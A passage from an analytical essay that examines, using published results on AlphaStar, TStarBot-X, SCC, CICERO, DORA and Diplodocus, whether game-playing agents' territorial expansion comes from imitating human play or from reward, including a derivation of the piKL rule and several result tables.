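Two other teams rebuilt much of AlphaStar's method with far fewer computers, and both found that learning from reward depended heavily on the human data. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at Tencent trained a Zerg agent, starting from 309,571 replays. They first copied AlphaStar's league as closely as they could, though their system processed training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. The main agent improved steadily, but in several repeat runs it settled within a few days on one of two early attacks.

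In Han and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning narrowed the agent's play even though the agent started from human games and was penalized for departing from them. Agents early in DeepMind's league also favoured quick rushes. Rewarding wins can therefore lead an agent to favour soldiers over growth, at least until its opponents learn to defend. Han and colleagues don't say how many bases supported their agent's attacks, and an early attack can follow one expansion, so the result is evidence more about the timing and variety of play than about expansion.

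To fix this, they added more human knowledge. They fine-tuned six copies of the supervised agent on six sets of replays, each showing a particular unit or strategy, and trained exploiters starting from these copies. They also wrote rules that pushed the main agent to respond sensibly to certain threats, such as preparing a defence after seeing enemy aircraft. None of the rules they list is about building new bases. After 57 days, the agent won 35 of 36 games against players of Master and Grandmaster rank, and one of the Grandmasters described its economic play as professional.

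Staying close to human play did not always help, though. The team's supervised agent lost some games to mid-ranked players, and Han and colleagues argue that tying the main agent to such a weak imitator kept it from improving. The main agent improved faster in the last 15 days, when they added a penalty for departing from its own version of about 12 hours earlier. This penalty applied only in the first four minutes of a match. The 380 points that the penalty for departing from human play added in AlphaStar's ablation probably depended on a good imitator.

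In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) trained an agent called StarCraft Commander to play the Terran race and found that a small number of replays was enough for respectable play. With the same training settings, 4,638 replays and 105,034 replays both produced an imitator that won slightly more than 70% of its games against the Elite bot. Replay quality mattered more than quantity, as 17,173 replays from better players raised the peak win rate to about 85%. An agent that can learn the game from fewer than 5,000 replays can presumably also learn a habit as common as expanding from them.

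Reinforcement learning then made the agent much stronger, but reward for winning did not reliably teach particular strategies. Human players often open with a quick attack by Reapers, fast soldiers that harass workers. Wang and colleagues report that exploiters rewarded only for winning had great difficulty discovering this attack and carrying it out well. They learned it once the team also rewarded them for following a human plan. So even an agent that starts from human play may fail to find a good human strategy if it is rewarded only for winning.

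Reward can change a trait that an agent first learned from people. In a Reddit question session, David Silver, one of AlphaStar's project leaders, explained that the agent first learned how fast to act from human data and that reinforcement learning could then speed it up or slow it down. Wang and colleagues measured such a change in their own agent. Its average rose from 250 to around 400 actions per minute during reinforcement learning, although it too was penalized for departing from human play. A similar comparison for bases and workers would be strong evidence of where the expansion came from.

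### Counting bases

Wang and colleagues made half of that comparison. They had their supervised agent play 400 games against itself on one map, and randomly picked 400 human Terran-versus-Terran games on the same map, by players rated above 4,300 MMR. For each game they counted command centers (the Terran base buildings), workers, and barracks, and measured the share of basic infantry in the army. The distributions of all four measures had similar shapes for the agent and for people. In most games, both built three command centers and five barracks.

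This is direct evidence for the copying explanation. The agent had never been rewarded for winning its own games, yet it took bases in the same pattern as the people it had copied. Imitation alone can therefore produce expansion in StarCraft, and someone who saw only that agent's games could mistake a copied habit for a plan to win.

Wang and colleagues give no matching counts for the agent after reinforcement learning. They do report that two professional champions, TIME and TooDming, were impressed by its long-term economy and its "constant harassing and expansion" after losing to it. So the agent was still expanding after 58 days of training on reward. But Wang and colleagues add that such play is common in the games of top professionals, so it could have survived from imitation or grown stronger because it won games.

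Vinyals and colleagues don't report AlphaStar's bases or workers before and after reinforcement learning either, but they released replays of every game it played online, which could be used to count them. The 360 games include, for each race, 30 by the supervised agent, 60 by the agent from the middle of training, and 30 by the final agent. Han and colleagues have already used these replays to count the units that AlphaStar's Zerg agent built, and found that it made only four kinds of fighting or support unit against other Zerg players. But they grouped the games by the opponent's race, not by AlphaStar's stage of training.

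A comparison of base and worker counts across training stages would have to account for differences in opponents. The matchmaking system gives better agents better opponents, whose attacks affect when an agent can expand. The counts would also have to come from the same minute of each match, because matches end at different times.

If the final agent expanded faster than the supervised agent, we would still need to compare it with human players. Suppose the final Protoss agent had a third base by the eighth minute in 70% of its games, and the supervised agent in 50%. Reinforcement learning would then have changed how AlphaStar expanded. But strong players may expand faster than average ones, and the team had fine-tuned the supervised agents on the games of strong winners. If those winners had a third base by then in 70% of their games, the final agent might only have moved towards the best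 players in its records. If they had one in 50%, copying would not account for the difference.

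## Where did human games enter CICERO's decisions?

CICERO uses a model of human play on every turn of every game, because its planner rates each possible move partly by how likely a person would be to make it. AlphaStar used no such model once its training ended, and whatever it had learned from the replays was already in its parameters. The human influence on decisions is therefore easier to locate in CICERO, and its designers published most of the numbers that determine how strong that influence is.

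### What the game records taught

The records came from webDiplomacy.net, where people play Diplomacy online. Bakhtin and colleagues obtained 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included dialogue, with nearly 13 million messages. A language model already trained on internet text learned from these games how Diplomacy players write. Another network learned to predict all seven players' moves from the board, the recent moves and the messages one player had seen. Its predictions are CICERO's anchor policy, the imitation of human play that the planner is designed to stay near. Other networks learned from the same games to predict moves without reading messages, guess what a person would propose next, predict whether a person would write at all, and recognize nonsense.

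Reinforcement learning trained only two of CICERO's networks, a policy and a value function, neither of which takes messages as input. That training started from a model of human play. The team also favoured good players, as DeepMind did when it fine-tuned AlphaStar on winners' games. CICERO's dialogue model takes a player rating from 1 to 5 as an input, and the team set it to 5 during play, the rating for roughly the top fifth of players.

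### One turn, from candidate plans to orders

CICERO's planner compares plans, each of which gives one order to every unit a player has. For each of the seven players, it draws 30 plans from the anchor policy. It then draws up to 1,024 more from the policy trained by reinforcement learning and keeps the 30 with the highest probability under that policy. These extra plans are meant to include strong moves that people seldom make.

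The planner then ranks all 60 plans by their probability under the anchor policy and keeps the top 35. If the 60 plans all differ, at least five of those kept must come from reinforcement learning, since the anchor policy supplied only 30. But those plans were also selected for how closely they resemble human play. The planner discards any plan ranked below the top 35, even if it would win France three centres.

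Next, the planner forecasts what the other players will do. It considers one opponent at a time, because Diplomacy players talk in private and Italy should not react to a deal that only France and England know about. If CICERO plays France, for example, the planner forecasts England's moves by running 256 rounds in which both countries choose plans by a rule that balances expected score against resemblance to human play. The policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses moves for the other five players, and the value function estimates how good the resulting position is for each side. The planner then combines the six forecasts, giving more weight to combinations of moves that fit together, such as one player's attack and another's support for it.

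Using human data to forecast other players' moves is different from using it for imitation. If CICERO, playing France, forecasts that England will withdraw from a centre because people in England's place usually do, it does not have to copy people when choosing France's move. When France then moves in, knowledge of how people play has made the capture possible, but CICERO chooses it for the expected score.

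CICERO then chooses the plan with the highest total among its 35 candidates. The total is the plan's expected score against the forecast, plus a small bonus for plans that people would be likely to play after the same conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which CICERO, as France, offers England a truce. England agrees to leave the English Channel if France withdraws from Kiel and Holland, both supply centres. CICERO pulls back its fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because the planner calculates that leaving would make France too vulnerable.

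The same planner chooses the plans that each message proposes for CICERO and for the recipient. CICERO's plan is the one it currently intends to play. For the recipient, the planner considers plans that are reasonably likely both in its forecast and in a model of what people would discuss at that point, and chooses the one with the highest expected score for CICERO. The dialogue model puts the proposal into words, and filters remove messages that contradict the plan or would reveal too much. CICERO replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and submits its latest plan when the turn ends.

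### The rule that weighs people against points

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced the rule behind the forecasts, which they call piKL. Let Q(a) be the score a player can expect from plan a, given what the others are likely to do, and let τ(a) be the probability of that plan under the anchor policy. The player chooses probabilities π(a) that make the following as large as possible:

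Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / τ(a) )

The first sum is the expected score. The second is the KL divergence from human play, and the anchor strength λ sets its price. To find the best probabilities, differentiate with respect to each π(a). Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the result has to equal the same constant, c, for every plan:

Q(a) − λ · ln( π(a) / τ(a) ) − λ = c

Solving for π(a), and gathering everything that is the same for all plans into one factor, gives

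π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ )

A plan's probability is therefore its human probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its expected score. For two plans A and B, the common factor cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

ln( π(A) / π(B) ) = ln( τ(A) / τ(B) ) + ( Q(A) − Q(B) ) / λ

The left side is the log-odds of playing A instead of B. On the right, one term comes from how people play and the other from the expected scores. Those scores depend on what the other players do, so piKL repeats the calculation many times and averages the results.

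The player's own policy comes first in this KL divergence, so the penalty for dropping a human habit completely is limited. But if people never play a plan, τ(a) is zero, and so π(a) is zero too, however valuable the plan is. CICERO can therefore give up a conquest that people favour, but it can't attempt one that has zero probability under the anchor policy.

The score term is there because imitation alone leads to bad mistakes. In one example, the imitation model gives a probability of about 94% that England will carry an army to Norway. Russia would much prefer the army to go to Belgium, so it thanks England for agreeing to that, although England never did. The model then gives Belgium a probability of 85%, because in human games such thanks usually follow a real agreement. One false message could therefore make an agent that only copied people move to a different centre. Bakhtin and colleagues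 report that planning removes this weakness.

### How much each value of λ allows

CICERO uses different anchor strengths for different tasks. Suppose people prefer plan A to plan B by 3 to 1, but B is worth 0.02 more on a scale from 0 to 1, where an equal share among seven players is 0.143.

| λ | Where CICERO uses it | Gain that offsets a 3-to-1 human preference | How often B is played if it is worth 0.02 more |
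|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Forecasts of other players, largest value | 0.33 | 26% |
| 0.03 | Self-play training | 0.033 | 39% |
| 0.003 | CICERO's own plan | 0.0033 | always |
| 0.001 | Forecasts of other players, smallest value | 0.0011 | almost always |

The third column is λ · ln 3, the gain at which the two terms of the rule cancel. For its own plan, CICERO picks the action with the highest Q(a) + λ · ln τ(a), so it chooses B if the gain is above 0.003 · ln 3 = 0.0033, a third of a percentage point of the final score. Even if people preferred A by 1,000 to 1, a gain of about 0.021 would be enough, provided that B was among the 35 candidates. At this stage, human preference mainly matters when the candidates have nearly equal Q.

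In self-play, the policy is tied to human play about ten times more strongly. A gain of 0.02 multiplies the odds of B by exp(0.02/0.03) = 1.95, so B goes from 25% to 39% and A remains more common. This increase does not compound over training, because the team kept the anchor policy fixed. Each update starts from the human odds of 3 to 1 in favor of A, so B becomes more common only if its estimated advantage grows.

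For its forecasts, CICERO draws λ from six values between 0.001 and 0.3. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) developed this method in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, for an earlier agent that played without messages. They suggest reading each value as a type of player, with a high λ for someone who plays much as people usually do and a low λ for someone who calculates. Their agent is built to assume a mixture of both types, but it plays as the calculating type. They also point out that AlphaStar and similar systems used a KL penalty mainly to help with exploration, whereas theirs is meant to help the agent model human partners and cooperate with them.

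CICERO also raises λ when its planner estimates that the value of the position varies widely over the next turn, because the team had noticed informally that people seem less sensitive to small differences in value when more is at stake. If the standard deviation of that value is 0.10, twice what is typical at the start of a game, λ roughly doubles.

On the first turn, the planner multiplies λ by ten because the team wanted both CICERO's forecasts and its own openings to resemble the variety that people play. For CICERO's own moves, this raises λ to 0.03, so a 3-to-1 human preference for one move outweighs any gain below 0.033 from another. Players begin to move towards the twelve unowned centres on that turn, so human preference influences CICERO's own play most when expansion begins.

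### Why the value term is partly human too

The reward term of the rule also depends on human play, because the value function behind Q(a) estimates a player's final score on the assumption that all seven players keep playing in a human-like way. The team trained this function on self-play games in which every player followed an approximate version of the same rule, with λ at 0.03. They used self-play because the roughly 100,000 final scores from human games are too few and too noisy to estimate the value of a mid-game position. They kept the human anchor because agents trained without one cooperate badly with people.

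The value function's estimate of what a new centre is worth assumes that neighbours respond much as people do. A quick conquest will therefore be valued less if people tend to unite against an early leader than if they tend to leave that leader alone. The reward is the final score, which in a drawn game depends on the squares of the players' centre counts, but human habits influence the value function's assumptions about how a player reaches that score.

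The anchor policy also reflects some pursuit of reward, since the people in the records were mostly trying to win. Jacob and colleagues have evidence of this from chess. They trained a network to imitate players rated 1900 to 1999, then added a search that also took account of each move's expected result. Adding the search raised the share of those players' moves predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3%. The network alone was also clearly weaker than the players it imitated. The search presumably improved the predictions because the players were looking for good moves too.

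If people take an undefended centre nine times out of ten because it helps them, both terms of the rule favour taking it, and either would probably be enough. We can tell which term determined the move only when the two disagree. In nearly all such cases, CICERO's own plan follows the score, though it can choose only from the 35 candidates.

### Matches against imitators of people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested the parts of CICERO in simulated games, with one agent of one kind facing six of another. Each pairing played 280 games, 40 for each of the seven powers. With seven players, equal play would earn 14.3%. The imitation agent did no planning and copied highly rated players when choosing its moves and what its messages proposed.

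| Single agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six CICEROs |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| CICERO with a value function learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| CICERO sending no messages | 13.7% | – |
| CICERO sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation agent sending no messages | 1.1% | – |

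These scores are better evidence of acquisition than AlphaStar's Elo ratings, because Diplomacy scores depend on territory. If the other six players split the rest of the map equally, a score of 32.0% would roughly correspond to 7.4 centres, 25.8% to 6.6 and 14.3% to 4.9. An imitation agent among six CICEROs would have fewer than three centres, which is fewer than any power has at the start.

Seven identical agents must average a seventh of the score each, even if none of them expands, so the imitation agent's 14.3% against copies of itself is no evidence that it expands. The table does show that an agent that copies people holds territory poorly against one that plans for its score.

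The share of CICERO's improvement that came from self-play depends on the opponents. Against imitation agents, CICERO scored 17.7 points more than pure imitation. Planning with a value function trained on human games accounted for 11.5 of those points, and the models trained by reinforcement learning for the other 6.2. Against six CICEROs, the difference was 9.8 points, with 3.7 from planning and 6.1 from reinforcement learning. The human-trained value function also came from reward in one sense, since it learned to predict final scores. Planning with it resembles the offline learning in *AlphaStar Unplugged*.

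In another of the team's tests, learning from reward through self-play added little until the training also modeled how people cooperate. Against six imitators that coordinated their moves, an agent scored 45% or 46% with value functions learned from simulated human-like play. It scored 47% with a value function from self-play that ignored how allies coordinate, and 55% with the one CICERO uses, which came from self-play that took this coordination into account.

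Against imitation agents, a silent CICERO scored slightly less than an equal share, while a talkative one took half the total score. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that people who exchange many friendly messages in human games tend to treat each other well. The imitation agents learned this pattern, so any player could get good treatment from them by writing often. Extra messages made almost no difference against six CICEROs. The imitation agents therefore gave away some of the territory in the first column because of a habit they had copied from people.

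None of these matches changes λ or removes the limit of 35 candidates. They compare planning with imitation and one value function with another, so they cannot show how CICERO would expand if its planner could consider any legal plan.

### Forty games with people

In the online league, CICERO averaged 25.8% over 40 games, and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. The match with the 25.8% in the table is a coincidence. The two averages are not independent, because the scores in each game add up to 100% and a higher score for CICERO leaves less for its six opponents. CICERO ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. Games ended after 1908, the eighth year of play, and negotiation turns lasted five minutes, which may have favoured a program that can plan quickly.

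CICERO's territory depended partly on support from other players' units. Bakhtin and colleagues counted the moves in which one player supported another's unit and the supported move took place. CICERO was involved in an average of 2.6 per game, compared with 3.5 for each human player. When they recomputed the orders CICERO would have given before any conversation that turn, its average fell to 2.1. Talking made CICERO better at joint attacks, but it still coordinated less than the people it was beating, so its higher score is unlikely to have come from imitating human alliances especially well.

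### Did it win by strategy or by talk?

Press coverage in 2022 credited CICERO with skill at negotiation and trickery. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested this in 24 further games, each with two to four people and with CICERO playing the remaining powers. The people knew that some players were AI. CICERO won 20 games, but it held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have been expected to win about 14 if every place had the same chance.

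A more useful result for the question of expansion is their count of supply centres at the end of the game:

| Power | People | CICERO | CICERO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

CICERO finished with more centres than people did with each of the seven powers. Averaged over the powers, it held 6.0 centres and people held 3.3, about what a player starts with. The samples are small (people played England only five times), and these players may have been weaker than those in the training records. Still, a program that only reproduced human expansion should not have finished with nearly twice as many centres as people playing the same powers.

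Wongkamjan and colleagues tested what messages contributed by having CICERO play 180 games against itself. In each game, only three of the seven agents could send messages. The messages were CICERO's normal ones, ones limited to content about moves, or ones picked at random from old games. Starting as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. The best kind of message added 0.2 centres compared with random ones, and the uncertainty around that figure easily includes zero.

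This agrees with the finding that extra talk hardly matters among CICEROs, but it is weak evidence about games with people or their imitators, where CICERO lost more than half its score when it was silent. In the games with people, Wongkamjan and colleagues found that when CICERO suggested a move that a person had not intended to make, the person adopted it 10.9% of the time, against 21.1% when another person suggested it. CICERO also seems to have broken promises to people less often than people broke promises to each other, in 0.8% of messages against 1.5%, though about half of the broken promises the researchers' software flagged were false alarms. People deliberately lied to CICERO about six times as often as to each other, and it still took more territory than they did. Its advantage seems to have come from choosing better moves while talking well enough to keep some allies.

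### The territory that reward accounts for

These results indicate that reward accounts for the territory CICERO held beyond what its imitation of people could have won. The same anchor policy without planning does badly against CICERO, and planning with a value function trained by self-play wins more of the map than planning with one learned from human games. The λ used for CICERO's own plan also supports this, because after the first turn a very small gain in expected score was enough to override a human preference.

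The results do not show that reward produced the kinds of expansion CICERO could consider. Every plan on its list either came from human game records or passed a check based on them, and the records had the most influence on the opening turn. CICERO may have needed those records to find any good plan, or it may have found the same captures without them. Even where reward did shape CICERO's expansion, that is weak evidence that it learned to acquire centres as a means to some other goal, because the Diplomacy score counts centres directly.

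Meta has published CICERO's code, so someone could measure the division between imitation and reward more precisely. On each turn, they could compare the plan CICERO played with the candidate to which the anchor policy gave the highest probability, and count the centres each would have gained against the same opposing moves. The difference, added up over a few hundred games, would show how many captures the score term added to those a faithful imitator of people would have made.

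## What do Diplomacy agents trained without human games do?

CICERO chose among plans drawn from human game records or checked against them, so its games cannot show whether an agent would find the same captures without those records. DORA (Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration), an earlier agent from the same laboratory, is a better test. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin and colleagues trained it from random starting parameters and rewarded it only for how a game ended. It trained without human games, so if it takes centres, it did not copy the habit from people.

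### How DORA learned to choose its orders

A Diplomacy player often has more than 10^20 legal actions on a turn, where an action is a full set of orders, one for each unit. DORA handles this with two neural networks. A value network estimates each player's final score from the board position, and a policy proposal network suggests actions worth considering.

On each turn of a training game, the program draws 250 actions for each player from the proposal network and keeps the 50 most probable. It then treats the turn as a small game in which each player picks one of their 50 actions and the value network scores the resulting position. The program looks for a Nash equilibrium of this game, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

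An equilibrium often requires players to choose at random. Suppose France can attack centre X or centre Y, and Austria can guard only one of them. The table below shows France's gains, which are Austria's losses, using payoffs from an example by Bakhtin and colleagues.

| | Austria guards X | Austria guards Y |
|---|---|---|
| France attacks X | −1 | +2 |
| France attacks Y | +1 | −3 |

If France always attacked X, Austria would always guard it. France does best by attacking X four times in seven and Y three times in seven, averaging −1/7 whichever centre Austria guards. DORA approximates such mixtures by regret matching. It simulates the small game for 256 rounds and keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the player's current mixture. Actions with larger positive totals get more probability in the next round, and DORA uses the average mixture over all rounds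 as its estimate of the equilibrium.

The program then uses this equilibrium to train both networks. The proposal network learns to make the equilibrium actions more probable, and the value network follows the rule

V(s) ← (1 − α) · V(s) + α · [ r(s) + γ · Σ σ(a) · V(f(s, a)) ]

where s is the position, σ(a) is the equilibrium probability that the players choose the combination of actions a, f(s, a) is the position that follows, r is any reward, γ is a discount on later reward and α sets the size of the step. The estimate for a position therefore moves towards the average estimate for the positions one turn later. Value spreads backwards from the end of the game in this way. Once the network has learned that 18 centres win, it can learn that 17 centres beside a weak neighbour are nearly as good, and eventually that a fourth centre in the first year is worth having. No one has to show the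 agent an example of expansion.

DORA can't learn the value of an action that its proposal network never suggests, so it also searches for new actions with a method adapted from an algorithm called double oracle. It takes one of a player's more probable actions, picks a random place on the map, and gives new random orders to all of that player's units next to it. During training, it generates 1,000 such variants and finds the one that does best against the other players' current policies. If the gain is large enough, DORA adds the variant to its list of candidates and computes the equilibrium again.

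Making small changes to good sets of orders worked much better than drawing sets at random. In tests on a two-player version of the game, an agent trained with neither method reached an Elo rating of 927, compared with 956 for random sets and 1,023 for local changes. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that a small change to a good action is far more likely to be good than a random action. The position in which only two Austrian actions spoil France's plans came from one of the agent's games against people, who found those actions quickly. After training with the local search, the final DORA suggests the right reply for Austria in that position without extra search during play.

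This search does not favour attack. A random change may send an army forward, pull it back or make it support a neighbour, and the program adopts the change only if the value network predicts a better result. Expansion is much easier to discover by accident in Diplomacy than in StarCraft. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, and a single order can move Austria's starting army from Budapest into Serbia, an unowned centre. Building a new base in StarCraft takes a longer series of correct steps, which may be why DORA learned to play well from reward alone but the AlphaStar agent trained without replays did not.

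### France against Austria

DORA's clearest success came in a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, in which France and Austria are the only powers. The target is still 18 centres and each side starts with three, so a player who reaches it has captured at least fifteen. DORA's reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so the first fourteen captures earned no reward on their own.

Five strong players of this version, ranked 1st, 8th, 16th, 22nd and 29th on webDiplomacy, played as many practice games against DORA as they liked, then 26 games that counted. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria. As France, which wins only about a third of games between agents of similar strength, it averaged 73%. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after the team corrected for luck in DORA's random choices.

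Imitation cannot explain these conquests, because DORA trained without human games. The usual scoring of draws, which awards points for each centre held, cannot explain them either. DORA learned to take centres early because they helped it win later, much as Bostrom's argument predicts. This is still weaker evidence than a similar result in StarCraft would be, because winning Diplomacy means holding territory.

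DORA's play was also far from perfect. An agent trained only to beat it won 90.5% of games, and still won 85.8% when DORA searched for new actions during play.

### One DORA among strangers

The results were different in the seven-player game. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a new DORA, again from scratch, and scored draws by sum of squares. They then tested one agent against six copies of another, so an agent as strong as its opponents would average 14.3%.

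The researchers compared DORA with three agents that had learned from human games. DipNet imitates human players and does no planning. SearchBot adds a one-turn search to networks trained on human games. DNVI-NPU learned by DORA's self-play method, but it started from networks trained on human games, and a fixed network that imitates humans supplied all its candidate actions during training. The researchers also trained a second DORA from a different random start.

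| Other agent | Its score against six DORAs | One DORA's score against six of it |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | 1.1% | 11.0% |
| DNVI-NPU | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| Second DORA | 3.2% | 7.5% |

A single agent with human training did extremely badly among six DORAs. A single DORA scored more than an equal share only against DipNet, the weakest opponent, and less than that against SearchBot. The last row suggests that playing strength alone doesn't explain these results, since two DORAs that differed only in their random start each did badly among copies of the other.

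Human games helped most against opponents that had also learned from human games. After 50,000 training updates, DNVI-NPU scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, whereas one SearchBot scored 0.5% against six copies of DNVI-NPU. With more self-play, DNVI-NPU's score against SearchBots fell to 34.3% after 100,000 updates and 28.4% after 300,000. When the team allowed the proposal network to change during self-play, the score was only 20.5% after 100,000 updates. Training on reward made the agent much stronger than the imitators it started from, but training it for too long or with too few limits moved it away from play that suited human-like opponents.

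### Why the number of players matters

France against Austria is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game can have several equilibria, but an agent that has learned one of them loses nothing when it meets an opponent from another. To see why, let u be France's expected score, which France wants high and Austria wants low. Suppose that France's policy p and Austria's policy q form one equilibrium, and that p′ and q′ form another. Then

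u(p, q) ≥ u(p′, q) ≥ u(p′, q′) ≥ u(p, q′) ≥ u(p, q)

The first and third steps hold because p is France's best reply to q, and p′ is its best reply to q′. The second and fourth hold because q′ is Austria's best reply to p′, and q is its best reply to p. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all the terms must be equal. A France from the first equilibrium therefore does as well against an Austria from the second as against an Austria from the first. If DORA comes close to any equilibrium in this game, it should play well against people, whatever conventions they follow.

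The argument fails with seven players, because two of them can gain together by taking from a third. Suppose Italy has an army in Tyrolia, Germany has one in Bohemia, and a single Austrian army defends the centre at Vienna. Either ally can take Vienna if the other supports the attack. If both attack, all three armies are equally strong and none of them moves, and if both support, neither army attacks.

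| | Germany attacks | Germany supports Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Italy attacks | no capture | Italy takes Vienna |
| Italy supports Germany | Germany takes Vienna | no capture |

Italy attacking with German support is an equilibrium of this turn, and so is Germany attacking with Italian support, since neither ally gains by changing only its own order. But if Italy has always played with a Germany that attacks, and Germany with an Italy that attacks, both support and Austria keeps Vienna. The same problem arises over which neighbour to attack, when to trust a neighbour at a border, and what a support order signals when players can't send messages. Bakhtin and colleagues take their results as the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has multiple equilibria, but say the results only suggest this. Their method is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium outside two-player zero-sum games.

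### Signs that DORA fought for territory

A low score among unfamiliar players could mean that an agent seeks few centres, or that it seeks them in a way that its neighbours punish. Bakhtin and colleagues report only scores for the seven-player games. Their paper and its appendices give no centre counts, opening moves or eliminations, so readers can't tell how fast DORA expanded or whom it attacked.

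The scores rule out a passive DORA. A power with three centres would score about 13% if all the players agreed to end the game at the start. Playing alone against six DORAs, DipNet scored 0.0% and SearchBot scored 1.1%. Scores that low are possible only if the DORAs took most of the lone agent's centres, or if one DORA won or nearly won by taking about half the centres on the map.

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) later supplied some of the missing counts in *DipLLM*. They ran games without messages among five agents, including DORA, DipNet and CICERO, and recorded how the games ended. All the agents played without search, which handicaps those designed to use it.

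| Agent | Human games in training | Won outright | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | none | 4.7% | 62.3% |
| DNVI | at the start only | 4.3% | 59.9% |
| DipNet | throughout | 1.1% | 68.8% |
| CICERO | throughout | 20.5% | 29.4% |

DORA, which trained without human games, conquered a majority of the map about four times as often as the agent that only imitates people. DNVI, which started from a human-trained network and then learned through unrestricted self-play, had almost the same record. So starting from human games seems to have made little lasting difference to how often an agent conquered the others or was conquered itself. CICERO's much better record shows how much an agent can gain when human data stays in the training.

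The best description of DORA's behaviour comes from three expert players consulted by Bakhtin and colleagues for their 2022 work. Each expert studied seven games by each of four agents without knowing which agent was which. One wrote that DORA "routinely picked fights in theaters it had no business being in", and another that it tended to attack too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. The third called its opening play as Russia "bonkers" and noticed that, as Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. He attributed this to its failure to account for human vindictiveness.

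These comments fit the idea that agents learn aggression from reward and human conventions from game records. DORA pursued centres because its score depended on them, but it did not know how people respond to an attack, which neighbours they treat as natural allies or which support orders they will match. Self-play could not teach it those things, because its opponents in training were copies of itself. However, the experts saw only 21 of DORA's games between them, and an agent that chooses its fights badly may look more aggressive than one that chooses them well.

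### Putting human play back into self-play

Diplodocus, which Bakhtin and colleagues built in 2022, kept DORA's self-play but added the anchor policy. It started from networks trained on about 46,000 human games, and it replaced regret matching with a version of the piKL rule, in which λ sets the penalty for departing from human play. The team dropped DORA's search for new actions because the human anchor made it unnecessary, so human records replaced some of the exploration that DORA had needed.

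The team trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High. In each round of planning during training, every simulated player used a λ of either 0.0001 or 0.1 in Diplodocus-Low, and either 0.01 or 0.1 in Diplodocus-High. For comparison, the team retrained the earlier agents and built BRBot, which learned the best reply to six opponents that only imitate people. The next table arranges the agents by how human games entered their training. Its fourth column gives scores from games among a varied set of programs, most of them trained on human games.

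| Agent | Starting networks | Human influence during self-play | Score against programs | Score against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | random | none | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | human-trained | none | 15% | – |
| DNVI-NPU | human-trained | candidate actions come from imitation | 20% | – |
| BRBot | human-trained | all opponents imitate people | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | human-trained | λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 29% | 26% |
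| Diplodocus-High | human-trained | λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 28% | 27% |

The last column comes from a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. In each game, one program played against six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. Four programs played 50 games each. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first, Diplodocus-Low third, BRBot sixth and DORA 32nd. The standard errors are three or four percentage points. The team does not claim to have shown that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

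DORA, which never trained on a human game, still expanded when it played against people. It scored 13%, which corresponds to between four and five centres if the other six players split the rest evenly. Had it stayed on three centres, it would have scored about 5% under the same assumption. DORA therefore held close to an equal share of the map despite its poor diplomacy.

In the table, the agents with more human influence won more territory, which could support the copying explanation. But if the drive to expand came from people, a weaker pull towards human play should reduce it. Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High scored one point apart, although their smaller λ values differ by a factor of 100. This is not a clean test, because both agents used the same small λ to choose their own moves in the tournament, but it gives no sign that a stronger pull towards human play makes an agent expand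 more.

If anything, the experts' remarks are evidence against imitation being the source of the aggression. One expert thought Diplodocus-Low sometimes played too aggressively, and called Diplodocus-High, which stayed closer to human play, "practical" and "boring". Another praised Diplodocus-High for letting weak allies survive when its units stood next to centres they could have taken, and faulted Diplodocus-Low for abandoning its own position to pursue "questionable adventures". The same expert also saw Diplodocus-High pick fights with everyone in some games, so the contrast is only a tendency. In these games, closeness to human play seems to have brought restraint as well as skill at alliances.

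The team also measured how often each agent's most probable order matched the one a person gave in about 630 human games kept out of training. The match rate fell for DORA and DNVI as self-play went on, although DNVI had started by imitating people. Diplodocus-High kept matching human orders at a high rate while its score rose. An agent that only starts from human records can therefore lose much of what it copied. AlphaStar's designers kept a penalty on departures from human play to prevent this.

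### Players that learned from human text

Researchers have also had large language models play Diplomacy. Many of these models were not trained on game records, but all were trained on enormous amounts of human writing. That writing may well include advice on how to play Diplomacy, so the models are not trained from scratch in DORA's sense. They are a test of whether general human text is enough to produce expansion.

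DipLLM, which Xu and colleagues built, is a mixed case because it learned from human games indirectly. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, on games played by DipNet, which had learned to imitate people. A piKL search with DipNet as the human anchor estimated the value of each set of orders, and the training gave more weight to orders with higher estimates. In games without messages or search, DipLLM scored 23.0% against the mixed group of agents, and CICERO scored 20.8%.

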